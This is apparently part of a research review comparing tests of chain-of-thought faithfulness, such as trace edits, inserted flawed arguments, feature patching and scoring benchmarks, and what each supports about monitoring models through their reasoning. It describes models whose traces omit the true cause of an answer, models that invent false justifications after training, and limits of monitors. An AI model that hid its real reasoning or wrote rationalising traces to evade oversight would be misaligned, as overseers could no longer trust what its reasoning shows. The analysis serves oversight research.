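F_ID is ordinary trace-answer agreement. ID stands for in-distribution, since the model wrote m itself. F_OOD is close to flip-to-target, except that a correction sometimes implies the answer the model had already given, so the answer doesn't have to change. OOD stands for out-of-distribution, since the edited trace may be one the model would rarely write.

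The paper focuses on F_ID - F_Strong, the share of items where the answer matched the model's own trace but not the edited one. It reports an average of about 18 to 23 percentage points on RiceChem, AVeriTeC and CRUXEval, which fits its results only if we leave out the largest model. With all 12 models, the averages are 18 points on RiceChem, 24 on AVeriTeC, 24 on CRUXEval and 7 on TabFact.

The same scores also give the share of items where the answer did not match the model's own trace but did match the edited one, which is F_OOD - F_Strong. The table shows both kinds of disagreement, calculated from two rows of the paper's results. "Agrees only" means the item passed the agreement measure but failed the edit test, and "follows only" means the reverse.

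| Model and dataset | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong | Agrees only | Follows only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, CRUXEval | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.74 - 0.16 = 0.58 | 0.17 - 0.16 = 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, TabFact | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 - 0.21 = 0.08 | 0.59 - 0.21 = 0.38 | 0.33 |

Qwen3-235B has the largest drop in the study. For Qwen3-4B, looking only at the drop would give a disagreement of 8%, but the true figure is 46%. Averaging all 12 models in this way gives the following shares.

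| Dataset | Both | Agrees only | Follows only | Neither | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 46% | 18% | 12% | 25% | 30% |
| AVeriTeC | 46% | 24% | 9% | 21% | 33% |
| TabFact | 22% | 7% | 26% | 45% | 34% |
| CRUXEval | 23% | 24% | 8% | 46% | 31% |

The total is similar on all four datasets, but this looks like a coincidence because each total combines a very different mixture. For single models, the total ranges from almost zero to 59%.

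### What the two disagreements mean

An item can fall in the "follows only" column even if the model did not use the edited trace. Suppose a model writes "7 x 6 = 41; 50 - 41 = 9" on the ticket question but answers 8, which it worked out from the question, so its trace and answer disagree. The researchers then correct the trace, which now implies 8, and the model answers 8 again. It passes the edit test without having used either trace. The published scores combine corrections with counterfactual edits, so we cannot tell how many items are like this.

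Others clearly responded to the edit. In one RiceChem example, a model gave a student 6 points. After the researchers inserted the correct checklist, with two items marked True, the model gave 2. According to the paper, the model's own checklist supported the original 6, but the printed checklist marks only four items True. By the paper's rule, the answer disagreed with the trace before the edit and followed it afterwards.

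The "agrees only" column may include models that read the edited trace and rejected it, which is possible with any planted mistake. In this test, the models could not write that they had rejected the trace because they could add only the final answer.

Unequal pass rates also force some disagreement. If one test passes a share p of the items and the other a share q, they must disagree on at least |p - q| of them. For Qwen3-235B on CRUXEval, this minimum is 57% and the actual disagreement is 59%. The edit test was much harder to pass, and nearly every item that passed it also passed the agreement measure.

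Agreement therefore partly predicts whether a model will follow an edit. Depending on the dataset, models followed the edit on 49% to 75% of the items where their answer had matched their own trace, and on 14% to 37% of the items where it had not. Some of this difference comes from weak models that fail everything, such as Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 0 on all three TabFact measures. But the difference also appears within a single capable model. Llama-3.1-70B followed the edit on 72% of the CRUXEval items where it had agreed with its trace and on about 10% of the rest. For Qwen3-32B on RiceChem, the figures were 88% and about 73%, a much smaller gap.

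### Corrections, tools and instructions

Somov and colleagues found that models generally followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and TabFact and smallest on AVeriTeC. They conclude that editing a trace disrupts an existing answer more reliably than it repairs a wrong one.

The two edits applied to different items, though. A model received a correction only where its own trace had been wrong. Those items are probably harder, and the model may also be more likely to misapply the rule on them. The result is still surprising. A correction should be the easier edit to pass, because it implies the right answer, which a model can also reach from the question. Researchers could test the asymmetry properly by giving the same model both a correct and an incorrect trace for every item, whatever it had written itself.

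Another experiment gave the models a tool that applies the rule. On RiceChem, the model passed its checklist to the tool, which counted the items marked True, instead of writing a grade itself. In most cases this reduced the gap between F_ID and F_Strong to less than 3 points, although 26 points remained for Gemma-2-2B on RiceChem and 18 for Falcon-3-3B. The size of the improvement on AVeriTeC is uncertain because this part of the paper gives starting gaps of 63 and 62 points for two models that have gaps of 41 and 17 in the main results.

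The paper concludes that the original gap was largely computational, meaning that models had trouble applying the rule. The experiment cannot establish this, because having the tool produce the answer also prevents a model from answering directly from the question, unless the model passes the tool something other than the trace. On CRUXEval, the paper itself attributes the gap in the stronger models to bypassing the trace.

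The accuracy results also fit poorly with the computational explanation. When a tool applied the rule perfectly, average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval and from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC, and it barely changed on RiceChem. Accuracy should have risen if the models had only been misapplying the rule. Badly formed tool calls may explain some of the losses, but we would also expect losses if the models had often been giving right answers after wrong traces, because the tool gives the answer a trace implies even when the trace is wrong.

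The researchers also told models that someone might have altered the trace and that they should trust it over the question. If models had been rejecting the edits as mistakes, this should have raised F_Strong. On AVeriTeC, the strongest version of the instruction did raise it for some large models, from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1-70B. It lowered the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.31 to 0.21, and hardly affected Qwen3-235B on CRUXEval.

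On AVeriTeC, the same instruction lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 40% to 0%. A model guessing between two verdicts would be right about half the time, so the scoring software probably could not parse most of its answers. Its low scores on that dataset, even without the instruction, may have little to do with faithfulness.

Training the model to prefer, in each pair of responses, the one that followed the edited trace worked better overall. It raised Qwen3-8B's F_Strong on RiceChem from 0.52 to 0.73. On AVeriTeC, however, agreement (F_ID) rose from 0.72 to 0.93, which on its own would have looked like a clear improvement, while F_Strong fell from 0.31 to 0.29. The gap between them grew from 41 to 64 points, even though the training had rewarded the model for following edits.

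### Flawed arguments inserted into a model's thinking

Han and colleagues tested 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems from seven tasks, including code, mathematics and law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote an argument with a subtle flaw that leads to a particular wrong answer. The researchers put this argument at the start of the model's thinking and let the model continue. They kept only the problems where the model's own reasoning had reached a different conclusion from the inserted argument, which were 73% of the total on average.

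They call a model faithful on a problem if it meets three conditions:

- **Consistent before the edit:** the unedited output passes their consistency check, which allows a change of conclusion only if the model justifies it.
- **Consistent after the edit:** the same holds for the new output, including the step from the inserted argument to the model's own reasoning.
- **Causal influence:** the conclusion of the reasoning, or the answer, differs from the one in the unedited output.

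On average, the models met all three on 50% of the problems, ranging from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. For two models, the paper gives more detail on agreement before the edit. The last two columns below show each model's failure rate multiplied by the paper's breakdown of its failures.

| Model | Consistent before the edit | Meets all three conditions | Fails through inconsistency after the edit | Fails through lack of influence |
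|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 73% | 15% | 10% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 93% | 56% | 27% | 9% |

These models therefore passed the agreement measure but failed the full test on about 26% and 36% of problems. In this setup, no output can fail the agreement measure and pass the full test, because the full test also requires the output to be consistent before the edit.

The inserted argument may still have had an effect in most of these failures. On the ticket question, for example, an inconsistent output might continue from an inserted "7 x 6 = 40" to reach 10 in the reasoning, then give 8 in the explanation without comment. More than half of the breaks in R1-Distill-Llama-70B's edited outputs came between the new reasoning and the explanation. In these cases, the inserted text had influenced the reasoning, but the effect did not carry through consistently to the answer. A monitor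 could detect this by comparing the reasoning with the explanation.

The gpt-oss models usually broke earlier. In 86% to 88% of their breaks, the new reasoning disagreed with the inserted argument without identifying a flaw in it, which is close to ignoring the argument. If the model also returned to its original answer, it failed both conditions, so inconsistency and lack of influence are not sharply distinct.

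Lack of influence was the main type of failure for Magistral-Small (75%) and MiMo-RL (69%), and across models on mathematics (54%) and code (51%). The paper's formula counts it as this type of failure when a model finds the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer, because nothing has changed from the unedited output. Yet the paper gives a self-correction as an example of a faithful response.

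The quality of the inserted arguments may also matter. Code and mathematics had the lowest scores, at 24% and 28%, compared with 70% for law. Human reviewers who checked a sample of the arguments approved them in 13 of 20 judgements on code, 15 of 20 on mathematics and all 20 on law. If an argument is too weak to mislead anyone, a model that dismisses it is not necessarily ignoring its own reasoning.

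### Reinforcement learning

Han and colleagues also compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses, whereas the reinforcement learning used on these models mainly rewards correct answers in the right format.

| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
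| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered the score by 14 points for MiMo and 10 for Olmo. The researchers suggest that the rewards caused these drops because they do not favour consistency. When the researchers applied a published reward for reasoning steps to outputs from the DeepSeek-R1 family, inconsistent outputs received a slightly higher average reward than consistent ones (0.67 against 0.63).

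Reinforcement learning on its own barely changed MiMo's score, so the rewards cannot be the whole explanation. The types of failure also suggest another cause. Failures through lack of influence rose from about 16% of problems in the version trained only with reinforcement learning to about 37% in the fully trained version, while failures through inconsistency fell from about 22% to 15%. The fully trained model therefore reached its original conclusion more often after the edit, either because it made less use of the inserted text or because it had become better at rejecting bad arguments. The score cannot separate these explanations, and the first would worry a monitor much more than the second. The two versions also faced somewhat different problems, because the filter kept 72% of problems for one and 54% for the other.

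### Shared features and their effect on the answer

Somov and Han and their colleagues edited text. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared their measures of feature overlap with a causal test on the same internal features. They took the features that were active at the answer both with and without a trace, removed them from the run without a trace, and measured the fall in the probability of the answer:

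Δp = P(answer) - P(answer with the shared features removed)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, Δp is 0.6. They did this for five open models on four datasets.

The shared features clearly mattered. Removing them from Qwen3-8B on LogiQA lowered the probability of the answer by an average of 0.67. Removing the same number of features that were active only in the run without a trace lowered it by 0.17. But the amount of overlap hardly predicted the size of the effect. The researchers split the items at the median on each measure, giving a high-overlap half (A) and a high-effect half (B), and calculated

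lift = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

The lift was 1.08, where 1 means the two measures are unrelated and 2 is the maximum with a median split. An item with high overlap had a 54% chance of a high effect, rather than the 50% expected by chance. The two measures therefore put about 46% of items in opposite halves, compared with 50% for unrelated measures.

This differs from the result for Qwen3-235B on CRUXEval, where unequal pass rates explained almost all the disagreement. Here, a median split gives both measures the same pass rate, so the disagreement comes from overlap and effect ranking the items differently, not from one measure being stricter.

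The relation may be weak partly because overlap varies so little. For Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, the cosine similarity of the features averaged 0.914 with a standard deviation of only 0.025, which leaves little variation to predict anything from. Δp also depends on the model's initial confidence, since an answer that starts at a probability of 0.4 can fall by at most 0.4. The relation was usually stronger in late layers and sometimes negative in early ones.

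Δp measures the causal effect of features, not of the written trace. The main version removes features from a run in which the model writes no reasoning. The researchers also removed the shared features from the run with a trace and found effects of similar size on LogiQA, but those features could still have come from the question. A model that ignored its trace and computed the answer directly both times could have high overlap and a high Δp. The study is good evidence that overlap is a poor substitute for measuring what features do, but it provides little evidence about how often agreement with a trace is misleading.

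Causal tests also disagree with one another. In a small comparison on Llama-3.1-8B and LogiQA, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that Δp had a rank correlation of only about 0.10 with tests that edit the text and 0.25 with the unlearning test. Text edits and activation patches disagreed on about 15% of steps in the lookup task, and many traces that omitted a hint still passed other causal tests. We would therefore find some of the disagreement between agreement measures and causal tests between almost any two measures of faithfulness.

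### Why there is no single disagreement rate

How often the two tests give different verdicts depends on the task, even for the same models. In Somov and colleagues' results, TabFact had the lowest share of items where the answer agreed with the model's own query but did not follow the edit, mainly because only 29% of TabFact answers agreed with the query at all.

How easily a model can solve the problem without the trace also matters, and can reverse the effect of size. Among the Qwen3 models on CRUXEval, the same share rose from 13% at 1.7 billion parameters to 58% at 235 billion, though not at every step. On RiceChem, it fell from 27% to 13%. A stronger model can work through a short program directly from its code, so it needs the written values less, but it still has to add up the checklist to grade a chemistry answer. The researchers give a similar explanation, and accuracy without a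 trace supports it, at 82% on AVeriTeC but only 27% on RiceChem. They did not report that figure for CRUXEval, where the explanation matters most.

The three studies also select items differently, so an average across them would have no clear meaning. Somov and colleagues edited both right and wrong traces. Han and colleagues dropped problems where the inserted argument supported the model's own conclusion, which removed about half of the paper-review problems but fewer than a tenth of the reading-comprehension problems. Wang, Wang and colleagues kept only items where the model gave the same answer with and without a trace, and agreement is least informative on those items.

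Finally, changing the pass criterion can change the score more than changing the model does. When Han and colleagues checked consistency at every step of the reasoning instead of treating it as one block, which gives a model more chances to fail, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 73% to 47% and R1-Distill-Llama-8B's from 58% to 31%. How the text is inserted also matters. When they pasted the flawed argument into a conversation with closed models, GPT-5.1 scored 13% on mathematics and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87%, though both had been consistent on at least 98% of the unedited problems. GPT-5.1 scored low partly because it often treated the pasted argument as the user's.

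A disagreement rate is easier to interpret when a study reports how many items passed both tests, only the agreement test, only the causal test, or neither, separately for each model, task and type of edit. With those counts, a reader can see whether the tests disagree because one is stricter or because they rank items differently. Readers can calculate the four counts for each model and dataset from the three scores that Somov and colleagues use, but not separately for corrections and counterfactual edits.

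## Which tests recognise a faithful explanation when the truth is known

When two tests disagree about whether a trace is faithful, researchers cannot tell which test is right without explanations whose faithfulness they already know.

Parcalabescu and Frank made the first broad comparison of tests without explanations whose faithfulness was already known. Their Comparative Consistency Bank applies eight existing tests and their own, CC-SHAP, to 11 open models on five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On e-SNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the share of Llama 2-7B's explanations judged faithful ranged from 1% on a hint test to 65% on a test that inserts a word into the question and checks whether the explanation mentions it.

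The two extremes are not quite comparable, because the 65% is for explanations written after the answer and the 1% is for traces. The four trace edits gave this model much closer scores, between 47% and 58%. With a trace, the model also answered only 32% of the questions correctly, no better than guessing among three options. Scores varied far more across the trace edits for Falcon-7B, which scored 0% with filler tokens and 99% with paraphrasing, as we would expect if it mostly ignored edits. The bank has no known truth to compare against, so it can show which tests agree but not which are correct.

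### Explanations that are faithful by construction

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to create a known truth by controlling the facts a model works from. One of their examples asks whether Rihanna is a singer:

1. Make two versions of a model. Give one the new fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other the new fact that she is a lawyer.
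2. Ask both versions, "Is Rihanna a singer?" Both should answer No, but for different reasons.
3. Write an explanation to match each version: "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer".
4. Give both explanations to the researcher version and score each one with the faithfulness test under examination.

The test should give the researcher explanation the higher score. If u is the faithful explanation in a pair, v the unfaithful one and Z the set of pairs, the test's causal diagnosticity is

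D = (1/|Z|) Σ d(u, v)

where d is 1 if the test scores u higher, 0.5 if it scores them equally and 0 if it scores v higher. A test that gave out random scores would average 0.5.

The other three tasks follow the same plan. In the counting task, for example, a model has to count the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". The answer is 2 both for an ordinary model and for one told that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture.

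In the main experiments, the new facts were in the prompt and the model's weights were unchanged, so the "faithful" explanation is the one that matches the prompt. This standard is reasonable for explanations of a decision the model has already made, but less so for traces. The researcher version might read "Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer" in its trace and answer No because of that sentence. The benchmark would still label the trace unfaithful, even though it produced the answer, and would mark down a test that correctly detected the dependence.

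### Results for five tests

Zaman and Srivastava tested Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each cell below gives the diagnosticity for Qwen and then for Gemma, rounded to two decimal places.

| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.56, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
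| Added mistakes | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |

Filler tokens did best overall and were the only test to score reliably above 0.5 on every task with both models. CC-SHAP had both the highest and the lowest score in the table, both on the analogy task, where the edits also worked worst. Without that task, the averages are 0.74 for filler tokens, 0.63 for early answering, 0.52 for both added mistakes and CC-SHAP, and 0.48 for paraphrasing.

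Poor edits may have weakened the results of the added-mistakes and paraphrasing tests, since a small model with 3 billion parameters wrote the edits. In one of the paper's examples, the model had to reword an explanation of why P. G. Wodehouse's favourite book could not have been *The Hunger Games*, and it added its own conclusion that the answer was No. If the answer changes after that rewording, we learn little about the original explanation.

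### How the scoring rule changes the result

The scores above are continuous, and all except CC-SHAP measure how far the probability of the original answer falls after the edit. The original tests by Lanham and colleagues were binary and recorded only whether the answer changed. On Qwen, the continuous version of a trace edit beat the binary version in 12 of 16 comparisons. The filler-token test on fact-checking improved the most, from 0.500 to 0.828.

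An early preprint of Zaman and Srivastava's paper concluded that all the tests often failed to beat a random baseline, a much bleaker result than in the published version. Its scoring differed in two ways. It gave no credit for ties, so binary tests scored close to 0 instead of 0.5. It also used the absolute change in probability, so a rise counted as much as a fall.

An example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the researcher version gives "No" a probability of 0.95 after the researcher explanation, 0.85 after the lawyer explanation, and 0.97 when dots replace either one.

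| Scoring rule | Researcher explanation | Lawyer explanation | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability (published) | 0.95 - 0.97 = -0.02 | 0.85 - 0.97 = -0.12 | 1 |
| Absolute change (preprint) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Whether the answer changed, ties worth half (published) | No change | No change | 0.5 |
| Whether the answer changed, ties worth nothing (preprint) | No change | No change | 0 |

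Gemma's score for filler tokens on fact-checking was 0.280 in the preprint and 0.893 in the published paper. We would expect a reversal this large if dots often raised the probability of Gemma's answer, as in the example. Paraphrasing, which the preprint called the most reliable test, ranked last among the trace tests in the published version.

The published scoring choices are easier to defend, because a tie is not evidence either way, and an answer that becomes more likely without its explanation did not depend on that explanation. But the ranking of the tests clearly depends on scoring details that have little to do with the edits.

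### What the winning score detects

In the hypothetical case, the probability after the edit is 0.97 for both explanations, so only the probabilities before the edit, 0.95 and 0.85, determine which explanation scores higher.

The same thing must happen in one of the paper's own variants. The standard filler test replaces each character with three dots, so a longer explanation leaves a longer row of dots. The variant replaces any explanation with a single short string, so both explanations in a pair leave the same text behind. As long as the model favours the same answer after each, the edit cannot affect their order. This variant did better than the standard test, scoring 0.948 for Qwen on fact-checking whether the string used dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks.

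Early answering has a similar problem on fact-checking. The test keeps the first third of each explanation, which removes the only part that differs. One explanation is cut to "Rihanna is a" and the other to "Rihanna is".

The best scores on this benchmark mostly reflect how confident the model is in its answer after reading each explanation. The lawyer explanation contradicts the prompt, which probably makes the model slightly less sure. A tester could measure that confidence without editing anything, so the filler-token test's first-place ranking is weak evidence that it works as a causal test.

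Paraphrasing may have done badly for the same reason. Its score is 1 - (p - p'), where p and p' are the probabilities of the answer before and after the edit. Higher initial confidence lowers this score but raises the filler score. On the counting task with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the filler-token test achieved 0.903 and the paraphrasing test 0.137. A result that far below 0.5 means the paraphrasing test consistently rated the unfaithful explanation higher, which random noise would not produce.

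### Failed edits, written explanations and larger models

The benchmark relies on the model using the facts it receives. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring how likely each explanation was under the model, since an explanation that fits those facts should be more likely. The faithful explanation was the more likely one in nearly all fact-checking pairs, but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs. The edits for the analogy task contradicted well-known facts about capital cities, and they call the analogy results unreliable.

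They also tried MEMIT, a method that writes new facts into the model's weights. This comes closer than prompting to changing what a model knows, and it avoids explanations that simply repeat the prompt. The filler score for Qwen fell to 0.498 on fact-checking, where MEMIT's edits often failed. On counting, the edits worked better than the prompt had, but the score still fell, from 0.630 to 0.496. On analogy, the score rose to 0.768. The paper reports that, outside fact-checking, the editing method made no significant difference overall.

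The benchmark also assumes that explanations built from templates or written by GPT-4o can stand in for a model's own. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, the filler-token test scored between 0.485 and 0.528 on the four tasks, about the same as guessing, and the paraphrasing test did best. On the analogy and counting tasks, Qwen's explanations often left out the edited fact, so the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" may be wrong. It is unclear whether the filler-token test or the benchmark fails on natural explanations.

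Results were also inconsistent across larger models. With instruction-tuned Qwen models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the filler tokens test scored 0.663, 0.942 and 0.903 on counting, but 0.578, 0.692 and 0.538 on fact-checking. All of these models are small by current standards, and none is a reasoning model that writes long traces.

The method cannot assess hint tests, because they require the model to write a new explanation after the question changes. The study also did not include unlearning or activation patching. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two other ways to obtain a known truth. One uses traces that experts labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and the other uses tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate computations must have taken place. It cautions that both are tied to particular tasks. Jacovi and Goldberg's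 objection that people cannot see how the model reached its answer also applies to expert labels.

### Training on one measure and testing on the others

If several tests measure the same underlying faithfulness, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the rest. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* tests this with a framework called FaithMATE. The researchers claim only to show how far scores on the different measures change together, not which measures are valid.

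For each question, a model wrote 40 traces and the researchers scored them with one measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. The transfer from a training measure i to another measure j is

δ(i, j) = score on j after training on i - score on j before training

They did this with three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, two datasets (OpenBookQA and LogiQA) and two training methods, which makes 12 runs per training measure. The table shows the number of runs in which each score rose. A score that moved at random would rise in about six.

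| Trained on | Early answering | Added mistakes | Filler tokens | Paraphrase | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 12 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Added mistakes | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Filler tokens | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Paraphrase | 10 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Unlearning | 11 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 12 |

Training on one trace edit improved the score on another in 96 of 144 cases (67%). Training on unlearning improved the trace-edit scores and CC-SHAP in 47 of 55 cases (85%), so the researchers conclude that unlearning is the more reliable training target.

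That comparison leaves out one unlearning run, in which Llama-3.1-8B imitated high-scoring traces on LogiQA, because its results were exceptionally poor, but it keeps the corresponding runs for the trace edits. The table above includes the missing run. With it included, unlearning improved the four trace-edit scores in 36 of 48 cases (75%), compared with 67% for the trace edits, so it still transfers more consistently, but only somewhat.

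Transfer in the opposite direction was about as common: training on trace edits improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. The size of the improvement varied more. On LogiQA, training on filler tokens achieved about 79% of the gain from training on unlearning directly, while training on early answering achieved only about 23%. Filler tokens may therefore be a practical substitute, since scoring one example takes about 0.04 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for unlearning.

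Counting only the increases also hides some clear decreases. For Gemma-3-4B on LogiQA, 43 of 50 changes were statistically distinguishable from zero, but nine of those were decreases. Training the model to prefer traces that scored well on early answering lowered its unlearning score by 0.066.

### Whether the tests share one underlying quantity

The weakest relationship in the table is between added mistakes and paraphrasing. Training on added mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in eight of 12 runs. The paper suggests that the two tests conflict because the added-mistakes test rewards a model for changing its answer, while the paraphrasing test rewards it for keeping the same answer.

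In principle, a model can do well on both tests by changing its answer when a number in the trace changes and keeping it when only the wording does. If training makes the model better at the first and worse at the second, it may have become more sensitive to any change in the trace, whether or not the meaning changed. An experiment that merged pairs of trained Llama models fits this explanation. Merging the model trained on early answering with the one trained on filler tokens raised the early answering score from 0.12 to 0.38. But in all six merged pairs, harmless rewording changed the answer's probability more than it had before training.

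Early answering and filler tokens, by contrast, usually improved together, possibly because they measure a shared component of faithfulness. But both formulas also start from the model's confidence in its answer after reading the intact trace, so anything that raises this confidence can raise both scores.

One of the paper's examples seems to work this way. Qwen2.5-7B was asked which wheel would stop a car fastest. Before training, the model argued for dry brake pads in its trace but chose option A, a wheel with wet ones. After training, it still chose A, but now wrote that water increases friction because it "acts as a bonding agent". Its early answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92 and its filler score from 0.21 to 0.65. The trace now agrees with the answer, but it contains a false claim that the model may have invented to fit that answer.

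The researchers found this kind of repair behind most of the largest gains that several trace-edit measures shared. In four of 15 such cases, the model still gave a wrong answer. The eight gains specific to added mistakes came instead from shorter traces, which went from 899 to 730 characters on average, mostly by losing redundant explanation. Removing a repeated step makes it harder for the model to recover from an error in the remaining one, which raises the score without necessarily making the trace a better record of the model's reasoning.

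Only one to three of the 20 questions with the largest gains on the unlearning measure were also in the top 20 for any given trace edit. Together, the results do not support treating the tests as interchangeable measures of a single quantity. The tests more likely measure several partly related properties, including confidence after the trace, sensitivity to damage, and use of knowledge that the trace mentions.

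### Training models to depend on their steps

Swaroop and colleagues also used their step-replacement score for training, in a method they call LIFT. They trained the model on continuations in which an irrelevant fact had disrupted the reasoning, and on correct answers to preserve accuracy. The table compares Qwen3-8B after LIFT with the same model trained for accuracy alone.

| Measure | GSM8K, accuracy training | GSM8K, LIFT | StrategyQA, accuracy training | StrategyQA, LIFT |
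|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step replaced, later steps rewritten | 0.58 | 1.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Step replaced, later steps kept | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Step and later steps removed | 3.47 | 4.66 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% | 87% | 91% |

LIFT trained only on the score in the first row. Swaroop and colleagues take the gains in the next two rows as evidence that the improvement generalises. They also report no significant loss of accuracy, although Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41% and the reported error ranges do not overlap. Without the correct answers in training, Qwen3-8B's main score on GSM8K rose to 3.14, but its accuracy dropped to 39%.

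Appending the correct answers may also have worked against the aim. According to the paper, the procedure appends the right answer to the traces that the replacement disrupted most. If the disrupted reasoning led to a different answer, the model was learning to give an answer that its trace did not support.

In the question about playing happy hardcore at a funeral, replacing a step in Qwen3-4B's trace originally had no effect. After LIFT, each of the three steps scored about 3, so replacing any one of them cut the probability of the correct answer to at most e⁻³, or about 5%. A model that stops giving the right answer because of one irrelevant sentence does depend on its trace, but it also no longer uses good evidence in the question.

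Swaroop and colleagues warn that a model trained with LIFT could appear more faithful than it is, and recommend independent validation where safety matters. A second test is independent only if we wouldn't expect the training to raise its score without making the model more faithful. All three of their measures give a higher score when the original answer's probability falls, so a model that had merely become fragile would improve on all of them. Harmless rewording or a flip-to-target edit would help expose that fragility.

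## What each result supports in claims about monitoring

A developer who says that people can monitor a model through its written reasoning may be making any of five claims, and different tests are relevant to each.

| Claim | Tests | A pass supports | A fail supports | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coherence:** the trace is coherent | Trace-answer agreement, ratings of readability | A reader can follow the trace to the answer | The trace does not fully account for the answer, or the scorer misread it | Whether the model used the trace |
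| **Influence:** this trace influenced this answer | Trace edits, activation patching | The part that the tester changed affects the answer | The model ignored the change, repaired it or had the same information elsewhere | Why the model wrote that trace |
| **Disclosure:** a factor that drove the behaviour appears in the trace | Hint tests | The trace names a cause that the tester planted | The trace omits that cause, though it may show its effects | Causes that nobody thought to plant |
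| **Necessity:** the model cannot do the task without visible reasoning | The same task with no trace allowed | The model had to write something | The model can manage without a trace, though it may still use one | Whether the relevant part is in the text |
| **Detection:** a monitor catches a stated share of bad behaviour | Monitors scored against known behaviour | The monitor catches that share in the test | The trace lacked evidence, or the monitor missed it | Other behaviour, and models that try to evade the monitor |

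For necessity, a pass means that the model fails the task when it cannot write.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often use evidence for one such claim to support another. They want every published claim about oversight to carry a "licensing statement" that names the property at issue and what the researchers could see (such as internal activations, the raw trace, a summary or an explanation written for users). The statement would also mark each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. For example, a developer might have shown that its monitor notices when a trace mentions a leaked answer key, but only assumed that the model will mention a key when it uses one.

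### An illustrative update

Agreement between a trace and its answer supports coherence, but it is weak evidence that the trace influenced the answer. Suppose we think there is a 60% chance that a model used its trace on some question, and that a trace passes an agreement check 99% of the time if the model used it and 93% of the time if it did not. These pass rates are hypothetical, but a capable model could produce both on questions it finds easy. For a flip-to-target test, we assume corresponding pass rates of 77% and 11%, taken from Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's patching experiment on Qwen3-4B.

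A 60% chance is odds of 1.5 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two pass rates after a pass, or by the ratio of the two fail rates after a fail.

| Result | New odds | Chance that the model used its trace |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement check, pass | 1.5 × 0.99/0.93 = 1.60 | 61% |
| Agreement check, fail | 1.5 × 0.01/0.07 = 0.21 | 18% |
| Flip-to-target test, pass | 1.5 × 0.77/0.11 = 10.5 | 91% |
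| Flip-to-target test, fail | 1.5 × 0.23/0.89 = 0.39 | 28% |

If a trace passed the agreement check as well as the flip-to-target test, the 91% would rise only to 92%, even if the two tests were independent. In this example, failing the agreement check is stronger evidence against a trace than failing the flip-to-target test, but only about 3% of traces would fail the agreement check.

The borrowed figures are rough approximations. The 11% comes from patches at random positions, not from traces the model was known to have ignored. The 77% covers every step tested, whether or not the model used it. If ignored traces actually passed 30% of the time, passing the flip-to-target test would raise our confidence to 79% instead of 91%.

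### Influence without disclosure

In the hint test on the ticket question, a professor's remark leads the model to write "7 x 6 = 40; 50 - 40 = 10". When an experimenter changes the 40 to 41 and removes the result, the model answers 9. This is good evidence that the written product influenced the answer, but the trace still gives a monitor no information about the professor. Jia and colleagues make the same point when they call their three properties of a faithful trace logically independent. Changing a trace can change the answer even if the trace omits information from the question that also mattered.

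A sentence can also be useful to a monitor without affecting the answer. A model whose answer is already fixed at 10 might write "The professor says 10, so I will answer 10". Deleting that sentence might not change the answer, since the professor's remark is still in the question, but a monitor can learn from the sentence that the model relied on the remark.

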